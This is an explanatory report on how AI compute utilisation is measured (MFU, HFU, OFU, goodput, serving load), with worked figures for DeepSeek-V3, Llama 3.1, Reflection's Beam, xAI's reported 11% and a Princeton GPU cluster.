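CPUs load the data, start the programs and coordinate the work on a cluster, but a count of GPU-hours includes only GPUs. The number of CPU cores per GPU varies even within one cluster. On the university cluster, most servers had 12 CPU cores per GPU (48 cores for four GPUs), while the others had 64 (128 cores for two GPUs). Servers without GPUs are left out of the count even when they are busy.

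This omission matters more as developers build agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps with the help of other programs. The model runs on accelerators, but the web browsers, databases and software tests it uses run mainly on CPUs. Many training environments, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, also run mainly on CPUs. If the task is to repair software, every attempt needs a computer to run and test the code.

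Agents' demand for CPUs can change quickly. Stevens (2026), in *Poor resource utilization leaves AI capacity idle amid shortages*, reports an example from ScaleOps, a company that sells software for managing such workloads. One customer's workload went from zero to 42 CPUs in less than a minute and then fell idle again. If an operator permanently reserved 42 CPUs for a workload that needed them for six minutes an hour, the CPU-time utilisation of those CPUs would be at most 10%.

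Too few CPUs can also leave GPUs idle. If the tests for a training environment take longer than the model's calculations, the GPUs wait, and that time still counts as GPU-hours held. Buying more GPUs would not help. Mila likewise advises its users that when data preparation on the CPU is slow, adding GPUs only leaves more hardware idle.

Server CPUs became scarce in 2026. Evertiq's *Chinese customers face long waits for US-made server CPUs* (2026) relayed a Reuters report in February that Intel had warned some Chinese customers of waits of up to six months. AMD, the other main supplier, had told customers to expect waits of eight to ten weeks for some products. Intel's server CPU prices in China had risen by more than 10% on average. Tom's Hardware's *'CPUs are cool again,' Intel and AMD reporting spikes in CPU demand* (2026) later covered an investor conference at which Intel's finance chief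 linked the demand to agents and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, linked it to the growth of inference.

The shortage continued into the autumn. On Intel's earnings call of 29 October, chief executive Lip-Bu Tan said he was "disappointed" that Intel could not meet demand in the third quarter, and that he expected it to struggle to keep up with server demand in future quarters. Martin (2026), in *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand*, names agentic AI as a major driver of demand. Chip makers benefit from describing demand as strong, but Intel's admission that it missed sales is more persuasive than a forecast.

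Besides demand, Tan attributed the CPU shortage to problems with Intel's manufacturing process, an industry-wide lack of a packaging material, and an explosion that had shut down a factory in Israel. But an executive at a US company that builds systems with Intel chips told Martin that he had not seen such shortages among his business customers. He suspected that server makers such as Dell had secured enough CPUs for such customers, while the largest cloud companies were trying to buy everything available.

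## The share of peak arithmetic

Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the number of operations that a model needs in theory, divided by the number that the chips could have performed at peak speed in the same time. Unlike counters on a chip, which show how busy its arithmetic units are, MFU counts only the arithmetic that the model needs. Chowdhery and colleagues at Google introduced it in 2022 in their paper on the language model PaLM. CoreWeave tells its customers that MFU is the most relevant single number for training efficiency.

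*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022), which follows the PaLM definition, counts the operations in one forward and one backward pass through the model, regardless of the developer's chips or software. Two developers who train the same model on the same text therefore get the same count. If they also use the same type of chip, the one that uses fewer chip-hours has the higher MFU.

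### Six operations per parameter

A language model consists mostly of large matrices of numbers, its parameters. In the forward pass, the model reads a token and predicts the next one, and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass works out how to change the parameters to improve the prediction. It needs two matrix multiplications for every one in the forward pass: one carries the error back to the previous layer, and the other calculates the change in the parameters. Each parameter therefore needs two operations forwards and four backwards:

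Operations per training token ≈ 6 × parameters

MFU ≈ (6 × parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks ("experts"). For these models, the formula counts only the active parameters, those that a token passes through.

The factor of six leaves out attention, the part of the model that compares each token with others in the text. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives the fuller PaLM count as 6N + 12LHQT operations per token, where N is the number of parameters, L the number of layers, H the number of attention heads, Q the size of each head and T the length of the text in tokens. The second term grows with T, so 6N alone undercounts by more when a model trains on long texts.

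### The DeepSeek-V3 calculation

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published enough figures to calculate the MFU of the training run for its DeepSeek-V3 model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. Its main training stage covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s.

Operations needed: 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP

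GPU time: 2.664 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 ≈ 9.59 × 10^9 GPU-seconds

Speed achieved: 3.29 × 10^24 ÷ 9.59 × 10^9 ≈ 343 teraFLOP/s per GPU

The H800 is a variant of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower links between chips to comply with export rules. Its peak is about 989 teraFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and about 1,979 on eight-bit numbers. DeepSeek-V3's MFU is therefore about 35% measured against the 16-bit peak, or 17% against the eight-bit peak.

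Both denominators have supporters. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, always divides by the 16-bit peak, which gives DeepSeek-V3 an MFU of 35%. CoreWeave recommends the peak for the number format used in training. DeepSeek trained with a mixture of formats, using eight-bit numbers for much of the matrix multiplication, so the eight-bit peak, which gives 17%, is closer to what CoreWeave recommends. Pedersen and colleagues handle such mixtures with a weighted peak, based on how long the chip would take to do each part of the work at the top speed for its format. If 80% of DeepSeek-V3's operations used eight bits and the rest used 16, the weighted peak would be about 1,650 teraFLOP/s and the MFU about 21%.

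Nvidia's datasheets also list peaks "with sparsity", which apply only if the chip can skip certain zeros in the matrices. These are double the ordinary ("dense") peaks, and CoreWeave notes that published MFU figures use the dense ones. Using the sparse eight-bit peak by mistake would give an MFU of about 9% for DeepSeek-V3.

DeepSeek's own figures are higher than 35% because they include attention. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports an MFU of 38.9% or 43.7% against the 16-bit peak. The lower figure counts only each token's comparisons with earlier ones, which are all the model needs. The higher figure counts the whole attention matrix, including comparisons with later tokens.

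| Operations counted | Billion FLOP per token | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of eight-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six per active parameter | 222 | 34.6% | 17.3% |
| Attention to earlier tokens included | 250 | 38.9% | 19.5% |
| Whole attention matrix included | 280 | 43.7% | 21.9% |

All six percentages describe the same GPUs working at the same speed, yet the highest is two and a half times the lowest.

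The published total of 2.664 million GPU-hours probably leaves out time lost to interruptions, unless the run had hardly any. Zhao and colleagues measured a training speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 GPUs. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours, which is almost exactly the published total. If the total does leave out interruptions, the 35% describes the run while it was progressing, not all the time DeepSeek held the GPUs.

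Outsiders can also estimate a model's training compute by multiplying chip-hours by peak speed and an assumed MFU. The EU's rules on reporting training compute provide for such a utilisation factor. The assumed MFU has to be relative to the same peak speed used in the calculation. Combining the 17% with the 16-bit peak, for example, would give only half of DeepSeek-V3's training compute.

### Hardware FLOP utilisation

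Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) counts the operations that the chips perform rather than those that the model needs. The two counts differ mainly because of recomputation. The backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass, called activations, which take a lot of memory to store. To save memory, a developer can discard them and recalculate them when needed. Recomputing all of them requires a second forward pass, which raises the count from six operations per parameter to eight. In practice, full recomputation makes training 30% to 40% slower.

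HFU includes the repeated work and MFU does not, so HFU is always at least as high. In *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, one training step of a trillion-parameter model on 512 Nvidia A100 GPUs took 94.4 seconds with full recomputation. Recomputing only the activations that took little computation to recalculate, and dividing the work better between the GPUs, cut this to 71.5 seconds. From the step times, the slower version had an MFU of about 43% and an HFU of about 57%. The faster version had an MFU of 56.3% and an HFU of 57.0%, so HFU barely changed even though training became almost a third faster.

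### Why training runs stay below 100%

Peak speed is the speed a chip would reach if every tensor core worked in every cycle at the maximum clock speed, which is 1,830 MHz for the H100's tensor cores. When Pedersen and colleagues had an H100 do nothing but multiply large 16-bit matrices, limits on power and heat kept its clock at an average of 1,352 MHz. At that speed, the tensor cores would reach only 74% of peak even if they worked in every cycle.

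GPUs that train one model together constantly exchange intermediate results. According to Zhao and colleagues, up to 20 of the processing units on each H800 GPU handled this traffic instead of the model's arithmetic. An H100 has 132 such units, so if the H800 has the same number, this was up to about 15% of its units. Each token goes to eight specialised experts, and DeepSeek restricted these to at most four servers to reduce the traffic between servers.

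Adding GPUs usually adds communication, but the drop in MFU can be small. In *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, increasing the number of GPUs for a 530-billion-parameter model from 280 to 2,240 lowered the MFU from 56.0% to 54.2%.

DeepSeek split the model's layers among groups of GPUs, which work on each batch like stations on an assembly line. At the start and end of each step, some groups are idle because work has not yet reached them or they have already finished. This idle time took up 2.06 seconds of each 19.9-second step, or about 10%.

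**Load imbalance.** In a mixture of experts, the GPUs that hold popular experts receive more tokens, and the others have to wait for them. DeepSeek developed a method to distribute the tokens more evenly. Routine memory clean-up can also make GPUs wait. The AI company Reflection uses a training program written in Python, which clears unused memory automatically. According to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), individual processes paused for this at different times and delayed the rest, so Reflection turned off the automatic clean-up and made all the processes do it together every 50 steps.

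**Memory.** Some steps of the calculation move a lot of data for very little arithmetic, so the tensor cores have to wait. When memory runs short, developers have to recompute activations, which also lowers MFU.

Some of these losses are avoidable. At Reflection, one program for a minor calculation took up so much of each GPU that communication stalled, and replacing it shortened training steps by 10%. Other losses are worth accepting for benefits such as a larger model or a cheaper network.

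### Serving customers

MFU is much less informative for inference. A server that answers requests performs only the forward pass, so the count falls to two operations per parameter per token. The server first processes all the tokens of the prompt together (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time (decoding). To generate one token for one user, the GPU has to read every active parameter from memory, but it uses each for only one multiplication and one addition.

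Decoding with the Qwen3 model needs roughly 100 times as much data per operation as prefill, according to *FengHuang* (2025). *LIMINAL* (2025) modeled decoding for a few users at once and found that it used 1% or less of a chip's tensor arithmetic capacity.

Operators can raise this share by handling many requests together, because the GPU then reads each parameter once for the whole batch. But each request also has its own stored context, the key-value cache, which the GPU must reread for each new token. Larger batches do not reduce this reading per request, so memory speed still limits attention at any batch size, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The rest of the model can reach the arithmetic limit, as *LIMINAL* found for DeepSeek-V3 with large batches and short contexts, but the effect weakened as the contexts grew.

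DeepSeek's servers use a smaller share of peak arithmetic than its training run did on the same model and type of chip. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that they process up to 4,026 tokens per second per H800 in prefill and an average of 1,850 in decoding. At two operations per active parameter for each token, and leaving out attention, these speeds are about 30% of the 16-bit peak in prefill and 14% in decoding. The training run reached 35% by the same method.

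The way operators count tokens can distort an MFU figure. DeepSeek's headline prefill speed was 9,213 tokens per second, but the server had already stored results for 56.3% of those tokens from earlier requests, so they needed almost no new arithmetic. Applying the formula to the headline speed would give an MFU of 69%.

A decoding server running at 14% of peak arithmetic may already be reading from memory as fast as it can. Its tensor cores are often idle, but another job could use them only if it needed little memory bandwidth.

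The distinction between training and serving has also become less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, so much of the training consists of generating text. Reflection used about 10,500 GPUs for this stage and assigned 3.9 to 5.4 of them to inference for every one that updated the model. An MFU figure for the updates alone would cover at most about a fifth of those GPUs.

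### Overall FLOP Utilization

To calculate MFU, someone has to know the model's structure and the number of tokens it processes. When Nvidia reviewed its own clusters, only about 20% of the workloads reported an MFU. Pedersen and colleagues therefore developed Overall FLOP Utilization (OFU), which estimates a similar figure from two readings on the chip:

OFU = tensor-pipe activity × (actual clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

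If the tensor cores of an H100 are active in half of all cycles and the clock runs at 1,352 of 1,830 MHz, the OFU is 37%. A cluster's operator can calculate this for any job without access to its code. In one case, a low OFU led engineers to a debugging option that someone had left on in a training run on 256 GPUs. The OFU rose 2.5-fold after they removed the option.

Pedersen and colleagues first tested OFU on 3,500 matrix multiplications of known size. OFU was off by an average of 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the GPU and number format, and was usually too high because the counter includes zero padding. After a correction for this padding, at least 95% of the results in every group were within two points of the true value. The correction requires a separate measurement of each multiplication, so it isn't practical for routine monitoring.

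MFU and OFU agreed less closely across 608 real training jobs on Nvidia's H100s. Their overall averages were almost identical, at 25.1% and 25.0%, but the two figures for a single job differed by 6.2 percentage points on average, and the correlation was only 0.53. The paper's summary gives a correlation of 0.78, which leaves out 82 jobs whose software had miscounted the model's operations. Even without those jobs, the two figures were more than ten points apart for about one job in six. They were closer for large jobs, differing by less than five points on average in every size group from 768 GPUs upwards. In a month of training on 6,144 newer GPUs, the two measures' averages for each job had a correlation of 0.977.

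Some of the disagreement came from errors in MFU. One job on 288 GPUs had a reported MFU of 54% but an OFU of 26%. The training software had calculated MFU as if the model's experts worked with larger matrices than they did. Comparing the two figures revealed the mistake, but the OFU was still higher than the corrected MFU of 18%.

OFU also includes recomputed operations, so it is closer to HFU than to MFU. A video model trained on 256 GPUs had a reported MFU of 26% and an OFU of 34%. Pedersen and colleagues attribute the gap to a formula that left out recomputation, and including recomputation raised the reported figure to 33%. Under the usual definitions, however, 26% is the correct MFU and 33% is the HFU.

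A smaller error arises because the chip reports its clock speed only at single moments. Over a 50-minute test, this changed the result by less than a quarter of a percentage point. Another error affects the newer GB200 and is harder to assess. Nvidia has not published a separate maximum clock speed for that chip's tensor cores, so Pedersen and colleagues used the chip's general maximum.

OFU can also rise without any increase in useful work. During the month-long run, engineers sometimes switched from a mixture of number formats to 16-bit only. The GPUs performed about as many operations per second as before, but this took more of their tensor cores' time. Both OFU and MFU increased.

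### Goodput and the hours paid for

Any of these percentages can cover a whole reservation or only the time when a program is running well. For Google's TPUs, *CCL-Bench 1.0* divides the model's operations by the time the chips spent executing them. A chip that computes at half its peak speed for 60 seconds and then waits for 40 has an MFU of 50% by this method and 30% over the full 100 seconds.

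Goodput measures the share of time or work that advances a job. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025), a study of Google's TPUs, divides it into three parts:

- Scheduling goodput is the share of time in which all the chips that a training job needs are available together.
- Runtime goodput measures how much of the job's time on those chips leads to progress, after losses such as slow data loading and saving.
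- Program goodput measures how effectively the program uses the chips while it runs, much as MFU does.

Scheduling goodput is a stricter measure than occupancy. If a job needs 1,000 chips and one is missing, the other 999 may be assigned, but the job can't progress.

Reflection defines goodput for a single run as the time spent on training steps that contributed to the final model, divided by the run's total duration. Training programs regularly save their state in a checkpoint. After a failure, the run returns to the last checkpoint and loses any steps completed since then. The GPUs were fully active during the lost steps, so those steps count towards occupancy and device activity but not towards goodput.

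Reflection trained its Beam model on 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, with a goodput of 77.0%. The run recovered 103 times. In the median case, training resumed after 9.7 minutes but took another 34 minutes to return to 90% of its normal speed. Reflection counts the slow period after a restart against MFU, not goodput. MFU was 21% of the 16-bit peak in steady operation and 18% when the average included these slow periods.

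Multiplying 18% by the goodput of 77% gives about 14% of peak arithmetic over the whole 21.9 days. The model's published totals, 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens, give about 13%.

The 77% goodput figure counts as lost the 1.7 of the 21.9 days when Reflection used the cluster for other purposes, even if the GPUs were doing something useful. Without those days, goodput would be about 83%. It reached 92.3% in the last 3.4 days, after Reflection had introduced fixes that included more suitable intervals between checkpoints and better detection of faulty hardware.

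The GPU count also leaves out some chips. Reflection assigns 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack to its main job and keeps the other eight as spares, which do less important work until the main job needs them. If the Beam run followed this rule, its racks held another 768 GPUs. Including them would lower the 14% to about 12%, but that figure would not count any work the spares did for other jobs.

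## What utilisation levels have been found

Few AI developers publish utilisation figures, and those that do usually report them for a single training run. Figures for the rest of their work come from leaks, one-off disclosures and outside estimates. Universities, software vendors and survey firms have published figures for other kinds of cluster, but they usually measure utilisation differently, so a lower percentage does not necessarily mean a less busy cluster.

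### Large training runs

Meta described one large training run in unusual detail in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The company trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens with up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. The model is dense, meaning that every token passes through all its parameters, unlike in a mixture of experts.

Over 54 days, the run stopped 466 times, or about once every three hours. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for example to update firmware or change the training data. It attributed about 78% of the other 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Restarts were largely automatic, and engineers had to intervene substantially only three times. Despite the interruptions, Meta reported that the run spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training, a measure it calls effective training time.

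Meta reported an MFU of 43% on 8,192 GPUs, 41% on 16,384 GPUs, and 38% on 16,384 GPUs during a stage with texts of about 131,000 tokens. All three figures are percentages of the GPUs' peak 16-bit speed. MFU dropped from 43% to 41% because Meta doubled the number of GPUs but kept the total amount of text per step constant, so each group of GPUs had less to process at a time. Training speed varied by 1% to 2% over the day because the GPUs lowered their clock speeds in the midday heat.

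These figures describe the run while it was progressing. Meta also published the run's total operations, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a total of 30.84 million GPU-hours for the model. Together they give an average that includes lost time:

Speed achieved: 3.8 × 10^25 ÷ (30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600) ≈ 342 teraFLOP/s per GPU

MFU: 342 ÷ 989 ≈ 35%

At the 400 teraFLOP/s that Meta reported for 16,384 GPUs, the same operations would have taken about 26.4 million GPU-hours. The other 4.4 million GPU-hours are 14% of the total. Interruptions probably explain most of this gap, but not all of it if effective training time stayed above 90% throughout. The rest may come from slower stages, or from later training that is included in the GPU-hours but not in the operation count.

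DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, also averaged 35% of the 16-bit peak by this method. In April 2025, Meta reported a speed of 390 teraFLOP/s per GPU for Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models, which it was training in eight-bit format on 32,000 GPUs. If these were H100s, they reached about 20% of their eight-bit peak, or 39% of their 16-bit peak.

Reflection's figures for its Beam model in 2026 are lower, at 21% of the 16-bit peak in steady operation and about 14% over the whole period. The 608 Nvidia training jobs that Pedersen and colleagues examined in the same year averaged 25%. Published MFU has therefore not risen since Llama 3.1, though not necessarily because engineers have become less skilled. DeepSeek-V3 and Beam are both mixtures of experts, and training them requires GPUs to exchange more data per operation than training a model like Llama 3.1 does. Faster chips can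 also lower MFU if memory and networks don't speed up as much.

### The report of 11% at xAI

The best-known utilisation figure of 2026 came from a leaked internal memo by Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX executive who had become president of Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Business Insider quoted the memo in April in *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*. Nicolls called the training performance of xAI's compute "embarrassingly low" and said the company planned to improve it significantly within two months.

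The number comes from The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*, which cites one anonymous person who had seen the data in an internal memo. That person said that xAI, which had about 500,000 Nvidia GPUs, had an MFU of around 11% "in recent weeks". A researcher at a rival firm told The Information that 11% was extremely low, but that most of xAI's competitors found it difficult to exceed 40%. Nicolls's words support the general picture but not the exact number.

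The meaning of the 11% depends on which jobs and hours it covers. A single training run could average 11% while keeping all its GPUs active. A whole fleet could also average 11% if a third of its GPU-hours went to runs with an MFU of 33% and the rest were idle. The Information attributes low utilisation partly to bursts of training work alternating with quieter periods while researchers study the results. Quiet periods between runs lower a fleet's average but not the MFU of any one run, so this explanation fits a figure that covers many jobs. The figure also depends on which peak is used, because 11% of the eight-bit peak would be 22% of the 16-bit peak.

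News coverage compared xAI's 11% with higher figures for Meta and Google. Mujtaba, in *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, gives 43% for Meta and 46% for Google. benchmark.pl's *Sztuczna inteligencja marnuje miliardy. Wąskie gardła hamują rozwój*, a Polish summary of The Information's report, gives a range of 40% to 46% for such companies. Neither article gives a workload or a date for these numbers, but 43% is the highest MFU that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 in 2024, and Google reported 46.2% for PaLM in 2022. If the figures come from those papers, the comparison is between several recent weeks at xAI and the steady operation of two individual runs, one of them four years old, and it provides no information about average utilisation across Meta's or Google's chips in 2026.

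Mujtaba also misreads the 11% as the share of GPUs in use and concludes that only about 60,000 of 550,000 were working. All 550,000 could have been active while running at 11% of their peak performance. A better comparison is the 35% that Llama 3.1 averaged over all its GPU-hours. If xAI's figure used the 16-bit peak, the same arithmetic would have needed about 31% of the GPU-hours at Llama 3.1's efficiency. xAI's result looks much less unusual next to Beam's 14% over its whole period.

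The proposed causes are plausible but have not been measured. *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (2026), a blog summary of The Information's report, cites limited bandwidth and delays in synchronising tens of thousands of GPUs. Mujtaba blames immature software for distributed training. *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, from Tom's Hardware, points to the mixture of GPU types in Colossus 1, the data centre that SpaceX has since leased to Anthropic. When GPUs of different speeds train one model in step, the faster ones wait for the slower ones unless engineers give the slower ones less work. Mujtaba reports that xAI is aiming for 50%, which would be higher than any MFU that Meta reported for Llama 3.1.

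Some of the activity at AI companies may also have been intended only to raise reported usage. According to *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%*, some teams reran tests they had already completed so that they could report better usage. benchmark.pl says more generally that some researchers inflated their GPU figures because they feared the company would give their chips to another team. Neither account names a team or estimates how much computing was involved, and only the first mentions repeated tests.

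None of the measures in the previous three sections would reliably reveal this practice. A repeated test holds its GPUs, keeps them active and performs the same operations as the original, so it raises occupancy, SM activity and the fleet's average MFU. MFU counts the arithmetic a model requires, whether or not the model is useful. To find repeated tests, a manager would have to compare the jobs' programs, settings and data, and even then the team might have had a good reason to repeat a test, such as checking a surprising result.

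### Research experiments

Epoch AI expects research experiments to have lower chip utilisation than final training runs, because researchers wait between runs, jobs fail, and programs need debugging, whereas developers optimise a final run to keep the hardware busy. It gives no utilisation rate for experiments.

While it runs, an experiment on a few servers might also have a higher MFU than the final run, because small jobs need less communication than a run on thousands of GPUs. Meta's MFU fell slightly when it doubled the number of GPUs for Llama 3.1. But the experiment might leave its GPUs unused for longer before and after. Whether those gaps lower a company's utilisation depends on how it assigns chips. With a shared queue, another team's job can start as soon as an experiment ends, but if each team has a permanent reservation, its GPUs stay unused while the researchers decide what to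 run next.

The missing figure would cover a large part of developers' computing. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. For two Chinese developers, it estimates 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai over roughly the following year. The rest of the spending went to experiments, generating training data, unreleased models and similar work.

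Lower utilisation in this other work would change the split between final runs and everything else. A dollar buys the same number of GPU-hours for either purpose, but fewer operations if the GPUs are less busy. Suppose OpenAI's other research achieved half as many operations per dollar as its final runs. Final runs would then account for about 17.5% of the operations, although they took only 9.6% of the money:

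0.096 ÷ (0.096 + 0.904 × 0.5) ≈ 0.175

To estimate the cost of the Chinese companies' final runs, Epoch AI had to assume an MFU for them too:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × MFU × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Epoch AI assumed an MFU of 15% to 35% for the main stage of training. A run of 10^24 FLOP on H800s at $2 per GPU-hour would cost about $3.7 million at 15% and $1.6 million at 35%. Epoch AI assumed a lower MFU for reinforcement learning because that stage involves a lot of text generation. Its main text gives 5% to 20%, while its appendix gives 1% to 10%. These ranges are inputs to a calculation, not observed utilisation at MiniMax or Z.ai.

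### Serving customers

The load on servers that answer customers' requests follows the working day. Runway, which develops video-generation models, has users around the world, but its traffic is concentrated in North American working hours. *Borrowing the Night* (Dorsey and Kafonek, 2026) describes a peak at about 9 a.m. New York time and a low point at about 8 p.m., when demand can be less than half the peak. If demand rose and fell smoothly between 50% and 100% of its peak, a fleet large enough for the busiest moment would have an average load of at most 75%.

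Anthropic has tried to move some of its demand out of the busiest hours. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, reports that Anthropic began to count subscribers' usage between 5 a.m. and 11 a.m. Pacific time more heavily against their limits. These hours, 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. in New York, include Runway's peak. Alderson suggests that demand is highest then because people in both Europe and the Americas are at work. The change implies that Anthropic had more capacity available at other times, but it doesn't show how much.

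DeepSeek reported its server use for the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025 in *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview*. The service used an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight H800 GPUs, which was 82% of the peak of 278. DeepSeek used all its servers for customers during the day and moved some to research and training at night.

The 82% compares two server counts and does not measure how busy the servers were. It means that, on average, about 51 servers (410 GPUs) were not needed for customer requests and could do other work. DeepSeek did not report how much of this spare server time went to research jobs or was lost in switching.

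The same disclosure allows an estimate of the arithmetic. Customers sent 608 billion tokens that day, of which 342 billion matched stored results, and the models generated 168 billion. That leaves 434 billion tokens to process, at two operations per active parameter:

Operations needed: 434 × 10^9 × 2 × 37 × 10^9 ≈ 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP

GPU time: 226.75 × 8 × 24 ≈ 43,500 GPU-hours

Speed achieved: about 205 teraFLOP/s per GPU, or 21% of the 16-bit peak

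This calculation leaves out attention, so the true share was somewhat higher. The result lies between the 30% for prefill and 14% for decoding in the previous section, as expected. At those prefill and decoding speeds, the day's tokens would take about 43,600 GPU-hours, almost exactly the time the servers spent on the service. This suggests that the speeds are averages over the whole day, including its quiet moments, rather than the servers' top speeds.

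Runway has explained in more detail how it lends research the chips that serve its customers. Its program controls the number of GPUs for each model and moves whole servers between two clusters, one for customers and one for research. Runway keeps the clusters separate so that a faulty research job can't interrupt the service, but this means it takes 20 to 60 minutes to empty a server, shut it down and set it up in the other cluster.

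The program therefore moves servers according to a schedule instead of reacting to each change in traffic. It divides the week into five kinds of period, including a weekday peak from 8:30 a.m. to 12:30 p.m. For each period, it takes the last seven days of requests and adds GPUs to the model whose queue needs them most. It then simulates the queues and stops adding GPUs once 98% of requests to each model would meet their time limit.

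When the morning peak returns, the program stops research jobs on borrowed servers, puts them back in the queue and removes the servers. Jobs within a research team's reserved quota run on servers that never move. A server that moves to research and back every day spends between 40 minutes and two hours in transit, about 3% to 8% of its time, and an interrupted job may lose work. Dorsey and Kafonek nevertheless write that there is "no tradeoff", since users wait less and research gets more GPUs. They report that one night an entire block of GPUs went to research, but give no utilisation rate before or after the change.

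Even with perfect lending, an operator would not want every serving GPU to be busy all the time. Dorsey and Kafonek give the example of 100 GPUs that each complete one request per second, with 95 requests arriving per second. If arrivals rise to 110 per second for two minutes, 1,200 requests are left waiting. When arrivals return to 95, the GPUs can clear only five of these per second, so the backlog lasts another four minutes.

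They write the load as ρ, the rate at which requests arrive divided by the rate at which all the GPUs together can serve them. The average wait grows in proportion to 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), so it doubles whenever the unused margin halves:

| Load (ρ) | Unused margin | 1 ÷ (1 − ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10 |
| 95% | 5% | 20 |
| 98% | 2% | 50 |

Dorsey and Kafonek treat the last column as the approximate wait, in multiples of the time one request takes. This is roughly right for a single GPU. When many GPUs share one queue, the wait is far shorter because one of them is likely to become free soon, but it still rises steeply as the load approaches 100%.

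A large service therefore needs a smaller margin. A common rule adds GPUs in proportion to the square root of the load:

GPUs needed ≈ L + β × √L

Here L is the number of GPUs that would be just enough if requests arrived perfectly evenly, and β is a safety factor. With β = 1, a load of 100 needs 110 GPUs, which are busy 91% of the time, and a load of 10,000 needs 10,100, which are busy 99% of the time. In Runway's example, a pool of 4 GPUs can safely run at about 70% and a pool of 400 at above 95%. A developer that serves many models from separate pools needs more spare capacity than one that serves a single model from one large pool.

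A GPU counts as busy here whenever it is handling a request, so a serving fleet could have a load of 95% while performing arithmetic at a fifth of its peak rate.

### A university cluster in detail

*Plenty of Room in the Middle*, published in October 2026, uses measurements taken at Princeton University in autumn 2024. The researchers monitored 319 Nvidia A100 GPUs in 89 servers and analysed ten days of data, during which 150 people from 12 departments submitted 7,399 jobs. The monitoring program used about 0.9% of one CPU core on each server, so the university allowed it on a cluster in daily use.

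Across the cluster, SM activity averaged 29% and GPU memory use averaged 16%. Half of all jobs averaged below 5% SM activity, but long jobs raised the cluster average because they were busier and held their GPUs for more time. A third of the single-GPU jobs that ran for over eight hours averaged above 50% SM activity, compared with a tenth of all single-GPU jobs.

The 29% is an average over all GPUs, including any that had no job at the time. SM activity also counts threads that are waiting for data, so the GPUs must have achieved an even lower share of their peak arithmetic throughput.

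Despite this, the median wait for these GPUs was nearly two hours for a job that asked for one and two days for a job that asked for several. Low activity and long queues occurred together because each job had exclusive use of its GPUs.

Poor estimates of running time made the queues longer. Users had to state in advance how long a job would take, and only about a fifth of their estimates were within a factor of two of the actual time. Many were more than ten times too long. A scheduler has to reserve the full period requested, so a two-hour job with a 24-hour request may wait for a 24-hour gap. Users had a reason to overestimate, since the scheduler ended any job that reached its requested time.

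*Plenty of Room in the Middle* proposes that several jobs share one GPU. GPUs often have enough memory for this. Only 5% of single-GPU jobs ever used three quarters of their GPU's memory, and many jobs' memory use stayed stable for long periods. But if two jobs together need more memory than the GPU has, one can cause the other to fail. Sharing is riskier for training runs on many GPUs, because a delay on one GPU can hold up all the others. The study measured the opportunity for sharing but did not test how much more work the cluster could complete by sharing GPUs.

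Earlier studies of company clusters also found low utilisation. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* compares its method with that of Jeon and colleagues (2019), who studied Microsoft's Philly cluster, and with those of Hu and colleagues (2021) and Weng and colleagues (2022). These researchers took readings only every 15 to 100 seconds and could not measure how much of each GPU a job used. The 2019 and 2021 studies relied on Nvidia's "GPU utilisation" metric, which can overstate activity, so the true levels in those clusters may have been even lower.

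The Princeton figures are weak evidence about an AI developer's main cluster. Chemistry and chemical engineering together took 61% of the reserved GPU time, and computer science took 5%. About 95% of jobs asked for a single GPU, and only seven of the 7,399 ran on more than one server. Jobs on several GPUs took 26% of the GPU time, a share that the researchers expect to be much higher on clusters dedicated to AI. The Princeton cluster may resemble the part of a developer's research system where individuals run small tests, but nobody has published comparable measurements for such a system at a leading developer.

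### Clusters in ordinary businesses

The lowest widely quoted figure comes from Cast AI, which sells software to make cloud computing cheaper. According to TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'*, Cast AI found an average GPU utilisation of 5% in 2026 across tens of thousands of Kubernetes clusters on the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Many kinds of business use Kubernetes, which is software that starts and manages programs on groups of servers. Average CPU utilisation was 8%, down from 10% a year earlier.

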